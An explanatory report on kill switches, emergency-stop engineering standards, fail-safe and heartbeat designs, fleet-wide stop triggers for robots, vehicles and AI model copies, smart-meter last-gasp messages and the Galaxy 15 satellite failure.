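# Kill switches and dormant shutdown processes in robots and AI systems, and whether one unit can stop a whole fleet

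## What a kill switch is and what changes when there is a fleet

A **kill switch** is any means of forcing a machine or program to stop, usually because its ordinary controls are too slow or no longer work. The term covers the red button beside an escalator, the cord that cuts a speedboat's engine if the driver falls overboard, and the remote command that locks a stolen phone. Most of these devices stop one machine. But robots, driverless cars and AI models often work in groups that share software, a network and an operator. Engineers can give such a group a **fleet-wide trigger**, a mechanism that stops every unit in response to a single event, report or command. A person in a control room may set it off, or a program may do so because one damaged machine has reported a fault.

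Much of this equipment is inactive nearly all the time. A **dormant process** is a protective routine that stays inactive until some condition triggers it. In some buildings, for example, a metal link holds a fire door open until heat melts the link and the door falls shut. A shutdown routine in a robot's software is also a dormant process, but unlike the link, it needs a working processor and electricity.

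### The basic terms

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, defines an **emergency stop** as a function that is started by a single human action and averts or reduces a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress. A familiar example is the mushroom-shaped button on a lathe. Somebody has to see the danger and press the button, which is one reason ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and automatic protections and forbids using it as a substitute for them. "Kill switch" is a broader term that also covers remote commands and automatic cut-offs.

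The **safe state** is the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong. For the lathe, this means the spindle is at rest and the motor has no power. Cutting all power is not always the right way to reach a safe state. ISO notes that brakes and magnetic chucks (which hold a workpiece by magnetism) may have to keep working during a stop.

In a **fail-safe** machine, the failure itself triggers the safe state. On many lorries, air pressure holds the spring brakes off, so a serious leak applies them. A **fail-operational** machine keeps working safely after a failure, sometimes with reduced capability, as an airliner does when it loses one of its two engines. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that carmakers are moving towards fail-operational designs for legal and insurance reasons, as responsibility passes from the driver to the vehicle's technical systems.

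Unlike the lathe, a car is not safe if it loses power in the fast lane of a motorway. Engineers therefore use a separate term, the **minimal risk condition**, for the stable stopped state that a driverless vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of fallback methods, gives a stop on the road shoulder as an example and defines the requirements mathematically. Let $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of vehicle states (position, speed and so on) that count as safe under a given fault. A method that preserves the task has to keep the vehicle within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. A fail-safe method has to bring it, in finite time, into a set of stopped states $\mathcal{X}_{\text{MRC}} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ without violating the safety constraints on the way. Meeting those constraints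 is difficult because the stopping manoeuvre might itself cause a collision.

A vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than a safe state allows. A car on the hard shoulder in fog would be an example. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which deals with cars that a person drives from a distance, adopts this distinction from Stolte and colleagues. It also uses "fail-degraded" for a system that still performs its function after a fault, below its normal standard, while maintaining a safe state. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that "operational" and "non-operational" are too crude as labels for a car after a fault. What the car must still be able to do depends on whether it should continue in degraded form or only reach a minimal risk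 condition.

### Stop by command and stop by absence

Some stops require a person or device to send a command, which the machine must receive and carry out. In other cases, losing power, pressure or a signal is itself enough to stop the machine.

George Westinghouse built both kinds for railway trains within four years. His 1869 brake sent compressed air along a pipe to the carriages, so the driver's command had to travel the length of the train. The railway-history site Railway Wonders of the World describes the drawbacks. The brake was slow, and the carriages nearest the engine were braking hard before the air reached the last one. If the train broke in two and tore the hose couplings apart, the air escaped and the brake was useless.

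In 1873 he reversed the logic. According to ASME, the American engineering society, the new system kept the whole pipe under pressure and applied the brakes when that pressure fell. Each vehicle carried its own air reservoir and control valve, so the energy for the stop was already on board. A torn coupling now emptied the pipe and stopped the train. The valve on a carriage responds in the same way to a burst hose as to the driver applying the brakes. A bad leak in one carriage therefore stops all the others, which makes the train a small-scale example of a fleet-wide trigger.

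The two designs tend to fail in opposite ways. A lost stop command can cause a **missed stop**, where the machine keeps running despite danger. Losing the signal that keeps the machine running, for some harmless reason, causes a **spurious stop**, where it stops although there is no danger. Many devices combine the two principles. A person triggers a factory's emergency stop by pressing a button, but electricians usually wire the button as a closed switch that carries current during normal operation. The machine stops when that current is interrupted, whether by someone pressing the button or by a broken wire.

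A **dead-man's switch** stops a machine when its operator releases a control. On a walk-behind lawnmower, the user must hold a lever against the handle, and US law has required since 1982 that the blades stop within three seconds of release. A **watchdog** is an independent timer that resets or stops a machine unless the main program keeps restarting the timer. Typical intervals run from ten milliseconds to a minute or more. A home router that restarts by itself after its software freezes may have been reset by a watchdog. A **heartbeat** is a regular signal whose absence the receiver treats as a sign of failure. Some burglar alarms send one to a monitoring centre, so cutting the line raises the alarm.

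A signal of this kind shows only that whatever produces it still works. In 2003 a train driver died of a heart attack at the controls near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and his slumped body kept the dead-man's pedal down. Vigilance systems guard against this by requiring the driver to release the pedal and press it again when a warning sounds. Watchdogs have a similar weakness, because a small routine can keep restarting the timer after the rest of the program has failed. Careful designers therefore allow the restart only if self-tests pass.

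Designers choose what a machine does when an expected signal stops arriving. When a spacecraft receives no command for a set period, its computer may switch to a backup receiver and try again, since a permanent shutdown would lose the mission. A remotely driven car that loses its link cannot rely on its operator, so its designers must decide beforehand which onboard system will stop it. Standards differ on how much of this they specify. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* finds that ISO 21448 defines the minimal risk condition without naming who or what must achieve it, while ISO/TR 4804 assigns the manoeuvre to the automated driving system.

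### From one machine to a fleet

In this report, a **unit** is the smallest thing that can stop while the rest keep running. A **fleet** is a group of units that share an operator, controller or software.

In a warehouse, the unit is one robot with its own battery, motors and processor, and the fleet is usually every robot that takes its tasks from the same control system. For driverless cars, the unit is one vehicle and the fleet is every vehicle a company operates, perhaps across several cities. The company can reach these vehicles through remote assistance staff and software updates. In both cases, each unit is a physical machine that still has to stop somewhere if it loses contact with the controller.

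For an AI model, the unit is one running copy, or instance, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) in the memory of one or more chips and the program that runs them. The fleet is all the copies, which may be spread across several data centres. A single copy often serves many conversations or tasks, so ending one task may leave the copy running. The copy has no brakes or battery of its own, and the data centre's operator can end its process or cut the power from outside. But the stored weights survive, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can start another copy. Actions already under way in other computer systems may also continue.

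European law nevertheless uses the language of machines for such systems. The European Commission's page *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, which includes the ability to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A stopped lathe is easy to recognise, but somebody has to work out what the safe state is for a program halfway through a series of payments.

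When units are grouped into a fleet, designers must also decide how many of them one stop affects. ISO calls the predetermined section of machinery that an emergency stop device controls its **span of control**. The span is obvious for a single lathe, but for a fleet designers can set it at one robot, one aisle, one building or every unit that runs the same software. ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that the person at the button need not consider the effects before pressing it. Those effects are easy to disregard when the button stops one lathe, but would be much harder to disregard if it stopped every driverless car in a city, including those on level crossings and in front of ambulances.

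When units share software, one programming error can disable or endanger many of them together, which engineers call a **common-cause failure**. A fleet-wide stop is useful because a fault that appears in one unit may well exist in all of them. But it needs careful design, because the units may also share the stopping mechanism, and a fault there could prevent many of them from stopping.

### Stopping, signalling and detecting

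Three abilities are separate in practice, though talk of one machine "shutting down the fleet" tends to merge them. A unit may be able to stop itself, it may be able to make others stop, and the others or a central monitor may be able to detect that it has failed. A robot whose watchdog cuts the power to its motors has stopped itself, possibly without any other robot having a record of it. A robot with a jammed wheel and a working radio can't move but can still send a stop signal. If a falling shelf crushes both the radio and the processor, only detection from outside remains.

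Researchers who work on robot swarms, large groups of simple robots without a central controller, have studied fault detection most closely. Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore (2022), in *Resilient robot teams*, call detection endogenous when a robot finds a fault in itself and exogenous when robots find faults in each other. They consider exogenous detection more efficient and robust because it draws on data from the whole team. In one exogenous method, each robot flashes a light and its neighbours must flash back. A neighbour that fails to synchronise has a fault, but the flashes do not show whether the fault is in its lamp, its light sensor or its wheels.

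Time-outs have a similar limit. Many swarm systems count a robot as nonoperational if it does not respond to a message within a certain time, according to *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025). Most existing methods detect permanent failures after they occur, and intermittent faults are harder to catch. Silence alone is also ambiguous, since the robot may be asleep or out of radio range rather than broken.

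The opposite error, failing to detect a broken robot, may be worse. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) point out in *Bugs with Features* that a robot which cannot move but keeps broadcasting its heartbeat may go undetected. If the swarm's members steer by their distance from one another, healthy neighbours become anchored to the immobile robot, and their own neighbours become anchored to them. The whole swarm then stops advancing, even though nobody has issued a command and no protective routine has run.

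Cameras do not easily solve the problem, because a moving robot's camera picks up the robot's own motion mixed with that of its neighbours. Shefi and colleagues have each robot pause from time to time, so that any motion it sees while paused comes from the others. However, a robot that has paused to observe can look like a faulty one.

Another approach compares the members of a team. Bossens and colleagues describe a method that treats a change as a fault if only one robot experiences it, but not if the others do too. A related method, in which robots vote on which of their neighbours are faulty, can mistake a patch of slippery floor for a defect in the robot crossing it. Comparison also misses a fault that every unit develops at the same time, which matters for any fleet with common software. A robot under an attacker's control may behave normally, but Bossens and colleagues cite a scheme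 that can expose it by requiring each robot to supply cryptographic proof of its integrity before the team cooperates with it.

The same separation holds for copies of an AI model. A copy can end its own task if its operator has provided a function for that, but to stop other copies it needs access to a controller with authority over them. Monitoring software that runs separately from the model can detect the danger. A fleet-wide trigger works only if something detects the danger, the report reaches the other units or their controller, and each unit can then stop.

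This leaves three questions. How do engineers design a stop that works when somebody needs it? What can a unit still do for itself or the others when it is damaged, asleep or without power? And should any one unit be able to stop all the rest if its errors would then reach the whole fleet?

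## Engineering rules for stopping a single machine

A few standards now contain most of the engineering knowledge about stopping a single machine. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, dates from 2015 and has been under periodic review since October 2025. Its companion from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines. The current edition is from 2016, with a 2021 amendment, and a draft of a new edition went out for comment in November 2025.

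### The button and the reset

ISO requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. But it must not disable other protections, such as a mechanism that frees trapped people or a fire-suppression system. Once someone presses the button, dangerous movement must stop without further intervention and without creating new hazards, which may require a particular rate of deceleration or a fixed shutdown sequence.

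The stop then stays in force until a person resets it by hand, and no start command may take effect in the meantime. The reset itself must not start the machine. On a typical button, the operator twists the head until it springs out, then gives a separate start command.

Suppose a worker on a packaging line presses the emergency stop button and reaches in to free a jammed carton. A colleague at the other end of the line assumes the trouble is over and releases the button. If releasing it restarted the line, the first worker could lose a hand. ISO warns that even a correctly designed emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, so anyone reaching into the machine should first cut off its energy with a lockable switch.

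By default, each button must stop the whole machine. Designers may divide the machinery into sections if stopping all of it would create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. When they set the boundaries, they must consider the layout, what a person can see and hear from the button, and any dangers nearby.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine, which *Stop Categories*, from the robot arm maker Universal Robots, summarises. In a **category 0** stop, the machine loses power immediately. In a **category 1** stop, it slows down under control and loses power once it is at rest. In a **category 2** stop, it slows down in the same way, but its drives keep their power. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same numbering in NFPA 79, the American standard for industrial machinery.

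Category 0 relies on the least equipment, since only the switch that removes the power has to work. But a machine without power may take a long time to stop. A heavy centrifuge can coast for minutes, though its motor might stop it in seconds if used as a brake. A fast robot arm may also swing off its programmed path when its motors lose power.

Category 1 avoids both problems, provided the drive keeps working until the machine stops. According to ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of a manual for one of its robot controllers, the motors brake the arm and the drive units lose power after about one second. Using a timer is sensible because it cuts the power even if the braking has failed.

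A category 2 stop is useful for a pause, such as when an arm has to hold a part in position. It is unsuitable as an emergency stop because a fault in the drive could make the motors move again. ISO therefore allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and the choice between them depends on the risk assessment.

### From the button to the brake

In a common design, when a worker presses the red button to stop a factory robot arm carrying a gearbox, the stop signal passes through five pieces of equipment.

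1. The **button** pushes two pairs of electrical contacts apart. The force of the hand acts directly on the contacts, so it can separate them even if they have stuck together. A latch then holds the button down.
2. Each pair of contacts belongs to a separate circuit, or **channel**. Current flows through both channels while the arm is working, and pressing the button interrupts both.
3. A **safety relay**, a small device that monitors the two channels, opens its output contacts when either current disappears. If only one channel has opened, the relay still stops the arm, and it blocks a reset until somebody has dealt with the fault.
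4. The relay's outputs switch off the **motor power**. Older designs use two heavy-duty switches in series, so that one can break the circuit if the other has welded shut. Many modern motor drives have a function called safe torque off, which blocks the electrical pulses that make the motor turn while leaving the drive's electronics powered.
5. A **spring-applied brake** closes on each joint. During normal work an electromagnet holds the brake open against its springs. When the current stops, the springs clamp the joint and the arm keeps hold of the gearbox instead of dropping it.

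For a category 1 stop, the relay signals the drive to slow the arm, then switches off the power after a set delay. It checks that both power switches have opened before it allows a reset.

The channels carry current while the arm runs, so a cut wire, a blown fuse or a dead power supply stops the arm just as the button does. Westinghouse's brake pipe works on the same principle. If the button instead had to send current to the relay, a broken wire might go unnoticed until someone needed to stop the machine.

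A short circuit can defeat an energised circuit. If a crushed cable brings the two wires of one channel into contact, current can bypass the open button and the relay will register no change in that channel. The second channel can still signal the relay to stop the machine. Many relays also interrupt each channel for a fraction of a second at different times. If an interruption in one channel shows up in the other, wires from the two channels are touching. Designers may also run the channels in separate cables, because a forklift could crush a single cable carrying both.

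### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Even a two-channel stop can fail, and two standards grade safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, assigns the safety functions of machinery a **performance level** from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses **safety integrity levels** (SIL) from 1 to 4. Both limit the average rate per hour of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to protect anyone. Failures that only stop the machine do not count towards the limit.

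| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | SIL | At the upper limit, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 1 year |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 | 11,400 years |

The last column is based on a machine that runs day and night. For a protective function that is needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 instead limits the chance that the function fails when needed. At SIL 2, this chance must be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

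A designer determines the level a machine needs from how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Under ISO 13849-1, the level a design reaches depends on whether it has one channel or two, how long its components last, how many of their faults it detects, and how well it resists common-cause failures.

Engineers calculate the failure rate from component data, because confirming it by observation could mean watching a relay for a thousand years. The calculation covers random hardware faults but not programming mistakes, which the standards address by regulating how people design, review and test the software.

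Dangerous failures also become more frequent as the number of machines grows. If a warehouse runs 1,000 robots continuously, each with a stop function whose dangerous failure rate is at the upper limit for performance level d, its operator should expect nearly nine such failures a year (1,000 robots × 8,760 hours × 10⁻⁶ per hour). Some may go unnoticed. Each failure leaves one robot without that protection until someone repairs it, but a person is injured only if a danger also arises in that time.

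### Stopping without a wire

A robot that drives around a warehouse can carry its own red stop button, but it can't trail a cable to a button on the wall. If its operator needs to stop it from a distance, a wireless heartbeat can replace the current in the cable. A transmitter repeatedly sends a short message that permits the robot to run. The robot stops when the messages cease, whether because the operator pressed the stop button, the transmitter's battery died or the robot drove out of range.

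Radio links lose occasional messages for harmless reasons, so a robot that stopped after every lost beat would hardly move. The designer has to choose how many consecutive losses to tolerate. Let $N$ be the number of beats sent in a day, $p$ the probability of losing any one of them, and $k$ the number of consecutive losses that triggers a stop. If the losses are independent of one another, the expected number of spurious stops per day is

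$$N\,p^{k}(1-p).$$

The factor $p^k$ is the probability of losing $k$ beats in a row, and $(1-p)$ is the probability that the beat before them arrived. Including $(1-p)$ ensures that a gap longer than $k$ beats counts as one stop.

At ten beats a second, $N$ is 864,000. If 1% of beats are lost and the machine stops after three missed beats, the formula gives about 0.86 spurious stops a day. Raising the limit to five reduces this to about 0.00009 a day, or about one every 32 years.

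With the higher limit, the robot reacts 0.5 seconds after the last beat it received, instead of 0.3. At 2 m/s it travels 1.0 metre before it starts to brake, compared with 0.6 metres at the lower limit. Whether another 0.4 metres is acceptable depends on what may be in front of the robot.

The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but real losses often come in bursts, for instance when a steel rack blocks the signal. Suppose the average loss is still 1%, but each lost beat has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The robot would then make about 1,080 spurious stops a day with a limit of three and 270 with a limit of five. Raising the limit from three to five would therefore cut spurious stops by a factor of four, compared with 10,000 if losses were independent. Designers need measurements from the site, including how long the gaps last, before choosing the limit.

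Permission messages need to be recent as well as frequent. If a congested network queues them, a robot may keep receiving old permissions after its operator has pressed stop. Numbering or timestamping the messages lets the robot discard those that arrive late.

### Two research robots

Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, describe what happens when a wireless robot is not designed to handle a lost signal. They put two motorised rubbish bins in public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn for a total of 20 hours over two summers. Hidden researchers drove the bins with gamepads over Wi-Fi, and people in the plazas thought the bins were autonomous robots.

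The team decided against a physical emergency button on a moving bin. Instead, the bin moved only while a researcher held down a gamepad button. This dead-man's switch still depended on the stop command reaching the bin. In early tests, one bin went out of range just before the command arrived. Its motor controller, the circuit board that drives the wheels, kept executing the last message it had received. The researchers could not stop the bin from their own software because the link was gone.

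Bu and colleagues solved the problem with a watchdog on the motor controller board. The driving software must keep sending commands, even when the command is for zero speed. If one second passes without a message, the board shuts down the motors, whatever the previous command was. A bin moving at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s would travel 1.4 metres in that second, so the watchdog limits a runaway but doesn't prevent it. They also advise dropping old, unprocessed commands in favour of new ones when the link is slow.

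A fast vehicle needs more than one line of defence. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018), in *AutoRally*, present a one-fifth-scale truck for research on aggressive driving, which weighs almost 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h. Its safety system has three layers:

- **A relay in the throttle line.** The operator's hand-held transmitter keeps the relay closed. If the radio signal fails or the truck loses electrical power, the relay opens and the motor controller no longer receives the throttle signal.
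- **A switch between computer and human control.** The operator can take over the steering and throttle from the same transmitter, over a radio link that bypasses the truck's computer.
- **A stop message in software.** Any program in the system can send one, as can a button on the operator's screen or a separate stop box, whose single transmitter reaches every truck in range.

The layers fail in different ways. The software acts on the most recent message from each source, so if a stop message is lost, the earlier permission may still stand, much as it did on the rubbish bin. The stop box reduces this risk by repeating its message five times a second, but a truck at top speed travels five metres between messages. The relay does not depend on the software or that radio link, so the operator can still use it if both have failed.

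Goldfain and colleagues acknowledge that the truck lacks a true emergency stop, because opening the relay removes the throttle signal but leaves the motor and steering connected to the battery. A system that cut the power would have been too large and expensive for the vehicle and would have used too much electricity. This is a shortcoming by the standards for factory machines. The team claims that an operator can disable the truck "without delay", but bases this on experience with a research vehicle and reports no measured failure rate.

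### What European law requires

In the EU, many of these engineering rules will soon be part of a directly binding law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The regulation covers factory arms and warehouse robots but excludes aircraft, military machines and most cars, which have their own approval law.

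The regulation closely follows ISO on emergency stops. A machine needs at least one emergency stop device, which must be quick to reach and must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. Releasing the device must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. After other kinds of stoppage, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running.

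Mobile machines have separate rules for driving. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if its driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition makes some kind of heartbeat a legal requirement, though the regulation lets the designer choose the interval. The rubbish bin as first built would not have met this rule.

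For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation provides for a remote human supervisor where relevant. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The machine's own control system must still perform the safety functions, so its maker cannot rely on the supervisor to prevent a collision.

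Some machines use AI to perform a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a saw when it detects a hand. EUROGIP explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, will move the technical requirements for such systems from the EU AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, and the regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

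### When cutting the power is dangerous

Both the EU regulation and ISO 13850 exempt machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A two-legged humanoid robot nearly fits this exemption. A factory arm bolted to the floor is safest with its motors off and its brakes on, but a humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture. If the motors lose power, the robot folds at the joints, or topples if brakes lock the joints.

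A rough estimate of the danger treats the robot as a 60 kg mass on a rigid 0.9-metre leg, leaning by one degree when it loses power. It takes about 1.4 seconds to reach 45 degrees, which leaves a person beside it little time to move. By the time the mass reaches the floor, it has released about 530 joules, as much as a 25 kg sack of cement dropped from a little over two metres.

A category 1 stop lets the robot crouch or sit down under control before its motors lose power. This works when the danger comes from outside, for example when somebody walks too close. It is much less reliable when the fault is in the balance controller, the joint motors or the battery, because the robot needs all of them to sit down. Keeping the robot standing with its motors on would be a category 2 stop, which is not acceptable as an emergency stop.

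The existing rules are therefore hard to satisfy together. ISO's rule is that nobody should have to weigh the effects before pressing the button, but someone standing beside a robot that may fall has to do so. The EU regulation requires that a loss of power not lead to a hazardous situation and that no moving part fall. A balancing robot could meet these requirements with a reserve battery and an independent controller that makes it sit down, but both would have to be reliable enough to count as part of the stop.

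In 2025, ISO's robotics committee began work on a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, on legs or on wheels. It had not published the standard by the end of that year. Without one, a manufacturer has to justify its choice of stop through a general risk assessment. The simplest protection is to keep people farther away than the robot can fall, but this gives up much of the advantage of a machine built to work in spaces designed for humans.

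## Whether a damaged or sleeping unit can still run a protective process

A humanoid robot needs a reserve battery and a separate controller to sit down safely after a fault, because the main ones may have failed. Every protective process needs energy, working logic, and a path to the part that carries it out, usually a brake or an antenna. If a warehouse robot drives off a loading dock, the fall may tear out its battery, crash its processor or snap the cable to its brakes. Any one of these failures can prevent a shutdown routine from working if it depends on all three parts. A robot asleep in its charging bay may temporarily lack the same things.

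### Levels of "off"

An **idle** robot is awake and waiting for a task. Its processor, sensors and radio all work, so all its protective routines are available unless the program freezes. If it does, a watchdog that still has power can reset the processor. An independent watchdog chip has its own clock and a wire to the processor's reset input, and sometimes another to the switch that feeds the motors. Many processors have a cheaper built-in watchdog, but it may share a clock or a power supply with the processor running the program, so one fault can disable both.

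When a robot is **asleep**, its main processor has stopped and a small circuit stays on to wake it. That circuit may contain a clock, a battery gauge, a motion sensor or a **wake-up radio**, a simple receiver that responds to one particular signal. An ordinary radio might draw 50 milliwatts while listening, which would empty a 10 watt-hour battery in about eight days. A wake-up radio drawing 10 microwatts would take more than a century, though the battery would lose its charge on its own long before then. Wake-up radios usually have a shorter range than ordinary ones. The main processor also has to start before the robot can do anything complicated, which may take milliseconds for a simple controller and a minute for a full operating system.

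A sleeping robot is normally at rest, so the danger comes when it wakes. Suppose an operator sends a radio message at 3 a.m. to stop every robot in a warehouse, and one robot misses it because its receiver is off. At 3:30 its clock wakes it, and it drives into an aisle where people are working. The designer can prevent this by making the robot request permission to move each time it wakes, and stay where it is if it gets no answer.

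A machine that is switched off may still have standby power. Many servers contain a **management controller**, a small computer on the main circuit board with its own processor, memory and network connection. It runs whenever the server is plugged in. An administrator can use it to read the server's temperature, restart the machine or cut its power, even if the main processors have crashed. Unplugging the server stops the management controller too.

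*Evil Never Sleeps* (Classen, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of an iPhone's radio chips can stay on after the phone shuts down. The power management unit can supply each chip separately, so a chip can work while the main processor and operating system are off. If the owner switches the phone off, the Bluetooth chip can keep broadcasting a beacon for Apple's Find My network, but the chip for contactless payments loses power. If the phone shuts down because its battery is low, it keeps some charge in reserve, and both chips can stay on for about five hours.

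Some models can also serve as a car key, which requires a third chip that measures the distance to the car by ultra-wideband radio. When the phone's battery is low, that chip sleeps most of the time, and the Bluetooth chip wakes it through a dedicated wire when the car needs a measurement. A robot's designer could save energy in the same way, by leaving on one low-power receiver that wakes the parts that use more.

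After a manual switch-off, the phone's beacon lasts for at most 24 hours. Classen and colleagues traced this limit to the keys that the operating system loads into the Bluetooth chip before the phone shuts down. It loads 96 keys, each valid for 15 minutes, then starts the beacon program and closes its own link to the chip. When the keys run out, the beacon stops, even if the battery still has charge. This process depends on an orderly shutdown, so a phone crushed by a lorry may never load the keys. Another device with an internet connection must also detect the beacon and report the location.

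A machine with no power cannot run a program. It may still have a few joules stored in a capacitor, a compressed spring or a raised weight, and any protection has to come from that energy.

### What damage leaves

The protective actions a damaged unit can still take depend on whether it has lost its energy, its logic or its connection to the brake or antenna. The table below assumes a wheeled robot with spring-applied brakes, an independent watchdog and a radio heartbeat.

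| Condition | Stop itself | Warn others | Be noticed missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the heartbeat stops |
| Asleep | Already at rest | Only after waking | Only if it misses a scheduled check-in |
| Switched off, standby power on | Already at rest | Only through a chip that stays on | Only if a monitor expects a signal from that chip |
| Supply lost, some charge stored | Yes, by its brakes | One short message | Yes |
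| No power at all | Yes, by its brakes | No | Yes |
| Program frozen | Yes, by its watchdog | Only through separate electronics | Yes, unless another chip keeps sending the heartbeat |
| Radio broken | Yes | Only by light or sound | Yes |
| Brakes jammed open | Only by using its motors | Yes | No, because the heartbeat continues |
| Brakes, processor and radio crushed | No | No | Yes |

If the designer fitted a sensor on the brake and the program checks it, the robot can detect that the brake has jammed. A frozen robot can look healthy from outside if its radio chip automatically repeats the last heartbeat. Designers can avoid this by having the main program generate each heartbeat with a new number.

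A total loss of power is less dangerous than it sounds, at least for a robot on wheels, because the brakes close without electricity and the loss of its signal alerts whoever is monitoring the fleet. However, the robot cannot report what happened.

### Last-gasp messages

A warning needs far less energy than most stops, so a smart electricity meter can send one after its supply fails. *AMI and Reliability* (2020), a paper from the smart meter manufacturer Landis+Gyr, cites an estimate that only 20 to 25% of customers affected by a power cut report it to their utility. The meter can report the cut automatically, using energy stored in its capacitors to send one high-priority message, which the industry calls a **last gasp**.

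*Last Gasp Message Outage Notification V3.0* (2010), by EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, describes how a meter's network card sends the message when the voltage has been zero for more than 45 seconds, without any request from the utility's computers. The delay screens out brief interruptions, but the meter has to run on stored charge in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows that this is feasible. Suppose a meter has a capacitor of $C = 1$ farad charged to $V_1 = 5$ volts, and its electronics work down to $V_2 = 2.5$ volts. The usable energy is

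$$\tfrac{1}{2}C\,(V_1^2 - V_2^2) \approx 9.4 \text{ joules}.$$

Waiting 45 seconds at 0.1 watts uses 4.5 joules, and the remaining energy could run a 1-watt transmitter for nearly five seconds. The capacitor's full charge would run a 100-watt braking motor for less than a tenth of a second. A capacitor this size can therefore power a message, but the brakes need another source of force, such as a spring.

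The message also needs a route to the utility. In many networks, meters forward each other's messages, and a power cut may disable the neighbouring meters too. *Power Outage Detection and Reporting*, a patent text, describes a remedy in which the meter that loses power broadcasts a shorter packet than usual. Any neighbour that receives the packet estimates when the power failed, turns the packet into a normal alarm and forwards it to the utility. This works only if at least one neighbour can still transmit.

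Some messages get lost, but enough usually arrive to show which customers are affected, according to *Smart Meters Can Reduce Power Outages and Restoration Time* from NEMA, the American trade association for electrical manufacturers. This is the industry's own judgement of its products, but there is good reason to believe it. NEMA's *Smart Meters and Disaster Recovery* explains that utilities look for patterns in the reports. If a large group of meters on one power line reports an outage at the same time, the line is probably damaged, even if a few reports are missing.

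Single reports are harder to interpret. *Gaining Value from Smart Meter Data* (Johnson, 2016) compared meter reports with the outage records of a utility that was installing smart meters for its 1.8 million customers. It found two main obstacles to using the reports automatically. Many reports came from momentary interruptions, and the utility needed a correct model of which meter was connected to which line. In one incident, 13 meters did not communicate at all.

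A meter in a power cut has lost its supply but is usually undamaged, so its processor and antenna still work. A robot could use the same method when its battery fails, but not after a collision that breaks its radio.

### Galaxy 15

In 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped carrying out commands, although its power supply and transmitters kept working. Hall (2011), in *AMOS Galaxy 15 Satellite Observations and Analysis*, dates the failure to 5 April. Its owner, Intelsat, could no longer steer the satellite, and it began to drift east through an orbit it shared with many others.

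The satellite's payload stayed on throughout and rebroadcast any signal it received in its frequency band. Weeden (2011) compares it to an open microphone in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, a presentation to a United Nations committee. In early May, Intelsat tried to shut the satellite down by overloading its power system with strong radio pulses, but failed. Between May and December, operators of other satellites carried out 15 manoeuvres in response to the rebroadcasting. On 6 December, interference briefly interrupted a feed of American weather data.

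The satellite had a dormant process that could restore control by restarting the command unit if the battery ran down far enough. But its attitude control still worked and kept the solar panels facing the Sun, so the battery stayed charged. Engineers therefore had to wait until the **reaction wheels**, spinning wheels that absorb unwanted rotation, could no longer hold the satellite's orientation. The wheels gradually reach their maximum speed unless ground controllers command a manoeuvre to slow them down, which they could no longer do.

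The timing was hard to predict. Clark (2010), in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15*, reports that engineers first expected the restart in August. By Hall's account, the wheels reached their limit on 17 December. The satellite lost its orientation and soon had too little power for its payload, but the command unit did not restart until 23 December, 262 days after the satellite stopped responding to commands. The satellite had probably steadied itself for about 12 hours of each day and partly recharged its battery, although no telescope observations confirm this. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* states that the battery drained completely and the command unit then reset as designed.

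According to *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (2011), a Space News report, Intelsat ruled out a hardware failure because the satellite worked again after the reset. The company blamed an electrostatic discharge that had upset the onboard software. Engineers then wrote software patches, mainly to keep the satellite responsive to commands after a similar discharge and to shut down the payload automatically if the satellite received no specific ground commands for 21 days.

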